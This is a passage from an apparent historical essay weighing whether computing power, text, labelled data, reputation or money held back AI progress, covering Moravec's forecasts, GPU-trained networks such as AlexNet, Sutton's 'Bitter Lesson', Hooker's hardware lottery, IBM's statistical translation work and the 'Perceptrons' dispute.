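| Early 1980s | VAX minicomputer | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1994 | personal computer or workstation | a few thousand dollars | 30 MIPS |
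| 1998 | personal computer or workstation | a few thousand dollars | 500 MIPS |

(*Power and Presence* gives slower speeds for the 1990s, with 30 MIPS arriving in 1995.)

Several kinds of program began to work as computers got faster. Programs that could read most printed text appeared around 1990, on computers of about 10 MIPS. Cars steered themselves along roads using 100-MIPS computers. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. On a 1-MIPS computer the same run would have taken nearly five years, and nobody could have known beforehand that it would succeed.

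Moravec also noticed that the best method changed with the speed of the machine. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were handmade and computed as little as possible. At 100 MIPS, programs could compare an image with many hypotheses, which involved so many adjustable numbers that learning them from examples worked better than setting them by hand. Likewise, the first good programs for reading printed text used handmade detectors for parts of letters, and later ones learned everything from examples. This supports the view that slow computers led researchers to methods with limited potential.

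Some evidence fits the slow-program argument instead. Moravec mentions vision programs that could find objects in a cluttered bin but took about an hour on a 10-MIPS computer. He thought the task would need 10,000 MIPS to be fast enough for practical use. Nobody wrote a slow but working program for conversation.

The timing of the improvements suggests that speed caused them, but cannot prove it. Researchers also had more recorded speech and scanned text by the 1990s, and twenty more years of experience with statistical methods. When Hanson pressed him, Moravec said that computer power was the "pacing factor" under the conditions at the time. He accepted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got machines capable of a hundred trillion operations per second.

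Moravec's forecasts for robots suggest that he underestimated those bottlenecks. In 2000 about ten thousand mobile robots were working worldwide, and the smartest had roughly 10 MIPS. Customers wanted a robot to run for six months without a serious mistake, and rejected robots that drove into a corner or fell down the stairs after a month. Moravec expected that by about 2010 a robot with 5,000 MIPS would be able to do almost any simple chore. By then ordinary desktop processors were many times faster than that, but no robot could tidy an unfamiliar house. Robot vacuum cleaners, which he had also predicted, did sell in large numbers.

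### Neural networks on graphics chips

AI researchers achieved much more with the increase in speed that graphics chips brought. Manufacturers designed these chips for video games, which have to work out the colours of many points at once. Neural networks need the same kind of computing. A layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others uses a million multiplications, which form 1,000 sums that can all be computed at the same time.

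In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford used a graphics chip to train deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled examples one layer at a time. For large networks, the chip was up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor with two cores. Training a network with 100 million parameters took about a day instead of several weeks. The researchers measured speed and did not try to show that the bigger networks were more accurate.

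The next year, Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland tested whether speed alone would make an old method work better. They used the standard correction procedure of the 1980s to train plain networks, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. They trained the networks on images of handwritten digits, which they stretched and rotated slightly before each pass, as other researchers had done before. Only the size of the network and the graphics card were new. The card ran the training about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor.

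"Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition" (2010) describes networks trained on graphics processors. The largest had 12 million parameters and trained in under five days. It misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, a record at the time. The same training would have taken more than six months on an ordinary processor.

This is the closest thing to a clean demonstration that an old method had needed only more computing power, though the size of the improvement depends on the comparison. In 2003, a much smaller plain network built by Patrice Simard and colleagues at Microsoft had misread about 70 digits, so the larger one halved the errors. But the same team's convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in the image, had misread only 40, and it ran without a graphics card. A better design had already achieved nearly as much as the extra power did,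 and the difference of five digits could be chance.

AlexNet made a much bigger impression in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained this convolutional network of 60 million parameters to recognise a thousand kinds of object, using 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. Programs in the ImageNet contest could make five guesses for each photograph, and an error meant that all five were wrong. The Toronto entry had an error rate of 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. It averaged the answers of seven networks, but even a single network had an error rate of only about 18 per cent.

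Training AlexNet took five to six days on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. Processing one photograph takes about 700 million multiplications, and training went through the whole collection about 90 times, for a total of roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP. The table shows how long this would have taken on the computers in Moravec's account, under the generous assumption that they performed one FLOP per instruction and had enough memory.

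| Computer | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|
| 1-MIPS computer, 1990 | 15,000 years |
| Moravec's 20-MIPS workstation, 1992 | 750 years |
| 500-MIPS computer, 1998 | 30 years |
| Two graphics cards, 2012 | 5 to 6 days |

Most of AlexNet's methods were old. Convolutional networks and their training method dated from the 1980s, and researchers had long trained networks on altered copies of images. Dropout was new, and the team reported that without it the network overfitted badly, memorising its training images. They also used units that output zero for a negative input and passed any other input on unchanged. In a test on smaller images, a network of these units reached the same error rate six times faster than one with the older kind.

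AlexNet needed graphics cards, a few new methods and an unusually large collection of labelled photographs. Faster machines brought success here largely because researchers already had a method whose results kept improving as the network grew, whereas the Fifth Generation project had no such method for conversation.

### The bitter lesson

In 2019 Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion from cases like these in a short essay called "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers repeatedly try to build their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but in the long run general methods that can use more and more computing power do much better. He named two such methods, search and learning, and took his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He called the lesson bitter because researchers find it hard to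 accept that their own insights matter so little.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in "A Better Lesson". He pointed out that people had designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, which a network without that design would have to learn from examples. People also choose how the layers fit together and collect the enormous sets of examples, so in his view the work still needed human ingenuity, but in a different place, and Sutton had not counted it. Brooks added that computer chips were no longer improving at their old rate, so researchers could not rely on getting ever more computing power at the same price.

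The digit experiments support both of them. Simard's convolutional network shows how much computation a good human idea can save, as Brooks said. Cireşan's plain network matched it by using far more computation, as Sutton would expect. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared convolutional networks with transformers, which have much less built-in knowledge of pictures. The transformers did worse after training on about a million photographs and better after training on 300 million. Built-in knowledge therefore seems to matter most when computing power and examples are scarce, as they were throughout the period before 2010.

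Sutton's lesson explains one failure of the Fifth Generation project, since its programs relied on rules people had to write. But the project's theorem prover used search, one of his two general methods, and running 220 times faster did not extend its abilities from algebra to conversation. Sutton also chose his examples in hindsight, and all of them are successes. They show which kind of method won in fields where something eventually worked, but they would have given a researcher in 1975 little help in deciding which general method to support or how many decades to wait.

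### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available machines and software, not because they are better than their rivals. Neural networks are the main example. Most of the necessary methods existed by 1989, but the field took decades to accept them, which Hooker blames largely on unsuitable hardware. An ordinary processor carries out instructions more or less one after another and fetches its data through a narrow channel from memory, which makes it bad at the large multiplications that neural networks need. Graphics chips happened to be good at them. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

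The kind of chip probably explains only part of the delay. The 40- to 70-fold speed-up from graphics chips is what ordinary computers gain in eight or nine years if their speed doubles every 18 months. Even that figure may be too high, because programmers often compared a carefully tuned program on a graphics chip with an untuned one on an ordinary processor. Engineers at Intel, which sells ordinary processors and so had an interest in the result, tuned both in 2010 and found that the graphics chip was only about 2.5 times faster on average, a gain that ordinary computers make in about two years. Computers in general sped up far more than that between 1990 and 2010. Graphics chips made experiments practical much sooner, but researchers in 1990 would still have been short of computing power even with the ideal kind of chip.

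The Fifth Generation project is a difficult case for a simple version of this theory, because logic programming had machines designed for it and still did not become dominant. Hooker can answer that suitable hardware is only one of several things an idea needs to succeed. Her argument is weaker when she groups the Connection Machine with computers built for logic programming and poorly suited to neural networks, since Blelloch and Rosenberg trained large neural networks on it. Its price and the difficulty of programming it seem better explanations for its small influence.

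As Hooker argues, a lack of suitable software also delayed neural network research, and faster machines alone would not have solved this. AI students learned Lisp and Prolog, which are good for handling rules but awkward for neural networks. According to Hooker, no language was obviously suitable for neural networks until Matlab in 1992, and good shared tools appeared only in the 2000s. A laboratory with a fast computer in 1988 would still have had to write most of its own software.

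### Albanie's return to Moravec

In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie (2025) revives Moravec's claim that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware, half-jokingly calling it "the Compute Theory of Everything". Albanie had spent months at Oxford designing specialised networks for computer vision. In early 2021 a much simpler system beat them because it used far more computation in its initial training. He considers Moravec's claim one of the most consequential sentences in the field's literature, and expects the next generation of computers to bring further large gains.

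The claim fits computer vision after 2009 very well, and language models since then have strengthened it, but it fits the earlier cases badly. ICOT's machines were thousands of times faster at inference than a PDP-10, yet they brought researchers no closer to a computer that could hold a conversation. The robots Moravec expected by 2010 did not appear when the faster processors did. The claim seems to hold once a field has a method that keeps improving with more computation, so Albanie has better grounds for applying it to neural networks now than Moravec had for applying it to all of AI in 1976.

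Albanie's experience at Oxford also does not show how much of the gain came from computing power alone. A network that trains for longer usually trains on more examples too, and in 1980 hardly anyone had a large digital collection of text or labelled pictures.

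## Were text, labelled examples and money scarcer than computing power?

A program that learns from examples needs people to collect them and someone to pay for the work. Machine translation is a good case for comparing these needs with the need for faster computers, because the idea of using statistics to translate dates from 1949 but produced a working system only around 1990.

### Weaver's proposal

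Warren Weaver, a mathematician, directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation, a large American charity. In *Translation*, Weaver (1949) proposed translating with the methods of wartime code-breakers. He had heard of a mathematician who decoded a message of about 100 words without knowing it was in Turkish, apparently by using the frequencies of letters and letter combinations. Weaver suggested treating a Russian article the same way, as English "coded in some strange symbols".

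Weaver also saw how statistics might help with words that have several meanings. "Fast" can mean rapid or motionless, but a reader who sees enough of the neighbouring words can tell which. The simplest method would be a dictionary of every possible phrase. With a vocabulary of 2,000 words, a dictionary covering one neighbour on each side needs 8 billion entries, and one covering five on each side needs about 2 × 10^36. He called the number of such phrases "horrifying, even to a modern electronic computer". He wanted researchers to study the statistics of meaning first and find a less demanding method.

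*Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949* (Hutchins, 1999) reports that Weaver sent the memorandum to some thirty acquaintances and that it led directly to the first American research on machine translation. But researchers soon rejected the comparison with codes, because decoding a message is different from translating it. The decoded Turkish message, for example, was still in Turkish. Abraham Kaplan, at the RAND Corporation, followed up the idea about neighbouring words, but little else came of the statistical approach. Wilks (1993), a critic of the later statistical work, quotes a similar proposal from 1956 that he says contained virtually no experiments.

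### How IBM's program learned to match words

In the late 1980s, a group at IBM that had been working on speech recognition tried Weaver's idea again. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1990), in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*, described a program that translated French into English. Given a French sentence f, it looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e).

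The first factor, which favours good English, is the probability that somebody would write the English sentence e. The program estimated it from how often one word follows another. The second factor is the probability that a translator would turn e into the French sentence f, and it favours English that accounts for the French words.

To estimate the second factor, the program had to learn which words match without using a dictionary. Suppose it has only two sentence pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". It first assumes that every English word is equally likely to produce every French word. It then works out how likely each possible match is, counts the matches in proportion to those likelihoods, and uses the counts to set new probabilities. "La" appears with "the" in both pairs, so that match becomes more probable. This makes "house" a better match than "the"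 for "maison".

| Match | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" produces "la" | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| "the" produces "maison" | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| "house" produces "maison" | 33% | 50% | 57% |
| "house" produces "la" | 33% | 50% | 43% |

With more rounds, the correct matches approach 100 per cent. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues set out five versions of the method in *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (1993), and these figures are for the simplest, which ignores word order. The 1990 program also estimated how many French words each English word tends to produce and where in the sentence they go.

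The sentences came from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which by law are kept in English and French. IBM obtained about 100 million words of the English text and the corresponding French, and extracted three million pairs of sentences by comparing their lengths. From 40,000 of these pairs, the program learned that "the" usually becomes "le" or "la". It also learned that "hear" becomes "bravo" with a probability of 99 per cent, because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking members shout "Bravo!"

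In a second experiment, the program used a vocabulary of 1,000 English words to translate 73 new sentences. Brown and colleagues judged 48 per cent of the results to be reasonable translations, although some of those did not mean the same as the official version. Correcting the output took 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 for typing the official translations from scratch. The sentences were easy, so the program was promising but not yet a useful product.

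### Why it took forty years

According to Brown and colleagues, researchers dropped Weaver's approach after raising theoretical objections, but the real obstacles were weak computers and "the dearth of machine-readable text". In 1993 they added that any attempt in Weaver's day would have been "doomed to computational starvation". Sharman (1990) also cited the new supply of suitable text and the growth of computing power and storage by a factor of 100,000 to a million.

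The explanation is clearly right for 1949, when ENIAC could hold twenty numbers, but much weaker for the 1970s. IBM's 40,000 sentence pairs averaged 20 words in each language, which gives 400 possible word matches per pair and 16 million in all. If each match takes about 20 instructions, a PDP-10 running a third of a million instructions a second could have completed a round of the simplest version in about 16 minutes, and ten rounds in under three hours. The counts would not have fitted in main memory, so the program would have had to store and sort them on disk, which would have been slower but feasible.

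Translating was slower than learning. Brown and Mercer (2013, *Twenty Years of Bitext*) recalled in a talk that their workstations took ten minutes to translate a ten-word sentence. If those machines ran at about 2 MIPS, a PDP-10 would have needed about an hour. A laboratory could have tested a slow version of IBM's first translator in the 1970s, though improving it would have been tedious. In 1990, IBM used only about 1 per cent of its sentence pairs, so it already had far more text than its first programs used.

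Text was an obstacle, because the method needs texts paired with their translations, and few existed that computers could read. The collection of Canadian proceedings that researchers later shared begins only in the mid-1970s. IBM's group heard of the proceedings by luck, when John Cocke, one of the company's computer designers, started talking to a stranger on a plane.

Researchers' opinions also held back machine translation. Hutchins (1995), in *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation*, agrees that small memories and slow storage limited the translation programs of the early 1950s, but considers the lack of help from linguists more important. When IBM submitted its first paper on statistical translation in 1988, an anonymous reviewer wrote that by 1950 everyone had recognised that the approach was mistaken, and that "the crude force of computers is not science".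 The conference still accepted the paper. Even at IBM, Brown and Mercer had started the work while their manager was on his summer holiday, because he kept them too busy with speech the rest of the year.

### How much text was there?

When Mercer joined IBM's speech group in 1972, it had no computer-readable text to learn from. The group wanted natural English with a vocabulary of no more than 1,000 words. IBM's manuals used too many different words, so the group hired typists to copy out children's books. After about a million words, it gave up on those because they also used too many different words. It finally used a million and a half words from laser patents.

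Larger collections turned up later, mostly as by-products of other people's computing. The biggest was about 100 million words of legal testimony from the US government's 1969 lawsuit against IBM for abusing its dominance of the computer market. IBM employed hundreds of operators to punch the testimony onto cards. Newspapers also produced text as a by-product. Richard Giering, interviewed in *Online Before the Internet, Part 6* (Bjørner and Ardito, 2004), had helped the *Boston Globe* turn the tapes from its new computerised typesetting system into a searchable library. By July 1977 the *Globe* had stopped keeping clippings.

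The largest text collection was LEXIS, a commercial service that let lawyers search the full text of laws and court decisions. It opened in 1973 and held 2 billion characters by the end of that year. Wernick's *LEXIS-NEXIS Group*, a company history, reports that building it cost $14 million over 18 months. By 1983 LEXIS had 12.5 million pages, or about 31 billion characters if a page averages 2,500.

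Storing text on tape was fairly cheap. A standard reel of the 1970s was 2,400 feet long and held 1,600 characters per inch, so it could store 46 million characters if there were no gaps between blocks of data. Columbia University's *IBM Mainframe Magnetic Storage Media* gives the capacity as about 50 million bytes. The table uses that figure and counts six characters per word, including the space.

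| Collection | Size | Reels of tape |
|---|---|---|
| Laser patents | 1.5 million words | a fifth of a reel |
| Associated Press news (IBM, 1980s) | 20 million words | 2 to 3 |
| IBM legal testimony | 100 million words | 12 |
| LEXIS, end of 1973 | 2 billion characters | 40 |
| LEXIS, 1983 | about 31 billion characters | about 620 |
| 10 billion tokens, for training GPT-2 | about 40 billion characters | 800 |

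Gaps between the blocks would raise the last figure to perhaps 1,000 reels, but Columbia University's computer centre alone had thousands. A fast drive of the period read about 320,000 bytes a second, so it could have read all the text in about 35 hours, plus the time to change reels. Disks would have been far more expensive. Wernick quotes a price of nearly $50,000 for 100 million bytes when LEXIS was being built, so 40 billion bytes would have cost almost $20 million.

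By 1983, one company had nearly enough text to train GPT-2, but the training would have taken a Cray-1 about 1,500 years. A network small enough for a Cray-1 to train in a year would have needed far less text. The machine could perform about 5 × 10^15 FLOP in a year at peak speed. Under a rule that DeepMind's researchers published in 2022, which works out at roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter, that is enough to train a network of 6.5 million parameters on 130 million tokens. That much text would fill about ten reels of tape, and IBM's legal testimony alone would have supplied about enough of it.

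For neural networks that write text, computing power was much scarcer than text by the early 1980s. The comparison is a little unfair, because LEXIS was private and covered mainly law, and a university laboratory probably could not have obtained either collection. But a laboratory could have paid typists to enter text. One typist working at 60 words a minute would take about 28,000 hours, or 14 working years, to type 100 million words, and this would have cost far less than a Cray. Nobody with a neural network in 1980 had a reason to order that much typing, because no available computer could have trained a network big enough to show the value of so much text.

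### ImageNet

Labelled pictures were harder to get than text. ImageNet, which a team led by Fei-Fei Li released in 2009, began with about 3 million photographs and grew to 14 million in some 20,000 categories. The team took its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by meaning, and used search engines to find pictures for each one on the web. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, then marked the pictures that contained the object. Several workers checked each picture, because individuals made mistakes.

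A government agency could have paid for the labelling alone in 1985. If three people each spend two seconds on a picture, labelling 14 million pictures takes about 23,000 hours, or 12 years of work for one person. Including rejected pictures would multiply that several times, but the agency could still have afforded it.

Digital photographs were hard to get in 1985 because nearly all photographs were on paper or film. Scanning 14 million at one a minute would have taken over a century of working time. At 100,000 bytes each, they would have filled 28,000 reels of tape, and making the files that small would have required a compression method that became standard only in the 1990s. By 2009 people had put enormous numbers of digital photographs on the web for their own reasons. Cheap chips had made the cameras, the disks and the web possible, so the earlier shortage resulted largely from weak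 and expensive computers.

Hwang (2018) argues in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that neural networks could not have reached their later performance even if the data had been available earlier, because computers were too slow. The calculation for AlexNet supports this, since training it would have taken 30 years on a good 1998 desktop computer. An earlier collection like ImageNet might have brought the breakthrough forward by a few years once researchers had started using graphics chips, but hardly by decades.

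### The "Perceptrons" dispute

Research on neural networks also suffered from a bad reputation, which many people blame on *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert's 1969 book. A perceptron is an early neural network with only one layer of adjustable connections. Minsky and Papert proved that such networks cannot do certain simple tasks.

The best-known example is the task of responding when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a unit has weights w₁ and w₂ for its inputs and responds when the total exceeds a threshold t. It has to respond to either input alone, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. It must not respond when both are off, so t cannot be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ > 2t ≥ t, and the unit wrongly responds when both are on. Hwang cites the book to support the claim that early networks lacked processing power, but this result concerns what the network can represent, which a faster computer would not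 change.

A network with a second adjustable layer can do the task. Minsky and Papert knew that more layers were possible but suspected that studying them would be "sterile", though they called this a question for further research. There was no widely accepted way to train such networks at the time. Paul Werbos described a method in his 1974 thesis, but the method became popular only in 1986.

Historians disagree about how much damage the book did. In 1988 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart presented it as part of a successful campaign by one school of AI against a rival for the same funds. Papert admitted that year that hostility had been part of the motive. Minsky and Papert maintained that progress on perceptrons had already stalled for lack of theory. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, argued in 1996 that several groups had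 turned to other work before the book appeared, and that the story that the book alone had ended the research took shape largely after neural networks revived in the 1980s. Some research continued throughout, and in 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, working in Japan, published a forerunner of the convolutional network.

Olazaran's account seems more plausible than the story that the book alone stopped neural network research, but the book very probably made it harder to attract students and grants. Even a slow machine like the PDP-10 could have trained something like the 1989 digit-reading network in about a week, so if the field had been better regarded, researchers might have built useful small networks around ten years earlier, though not large ones. More powerful computers might also have improved the field's reputation, since a network that reads postcodes would have been hard to dismiss by quoting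 a theorem about two inputs.

### Money

Early AI was cheap by present standards. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 and received $7,500, or about $90,000 in today's money. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, contrasts the government funding of twentieth-century AI with today's funding from investors. It reports that training OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which is over a thousand times the Dartmouth grant after adjusting for inflation.

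But some early projects were well funded. Japan's Fifth Generation project spent about $417 million without producing a computer that could converse, so money was not enough when researchers chose an unsuitable method.

Funding often followed results. According to Brown and Mercer, IBM's head of computer science regarded their translation work as a luxury, and they feared he would cancel it. By the time DARPA gave them a three-year contract, they had a basic model and were beginning to get translations from it. When a slow computer delays the first convincing result, it also delays the money for a faster one. Funding can also disappear when results disappoint, as it did for translation after the ALPAC report.

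Early researchers could not have matched current results even with current budgets. A Cray-1 cost about $8 million in 1976, so $100 million, unadjusted for inflation, would have bought twelve. Running together at peak speed, they would have taken about 125 years to train GPT-2.
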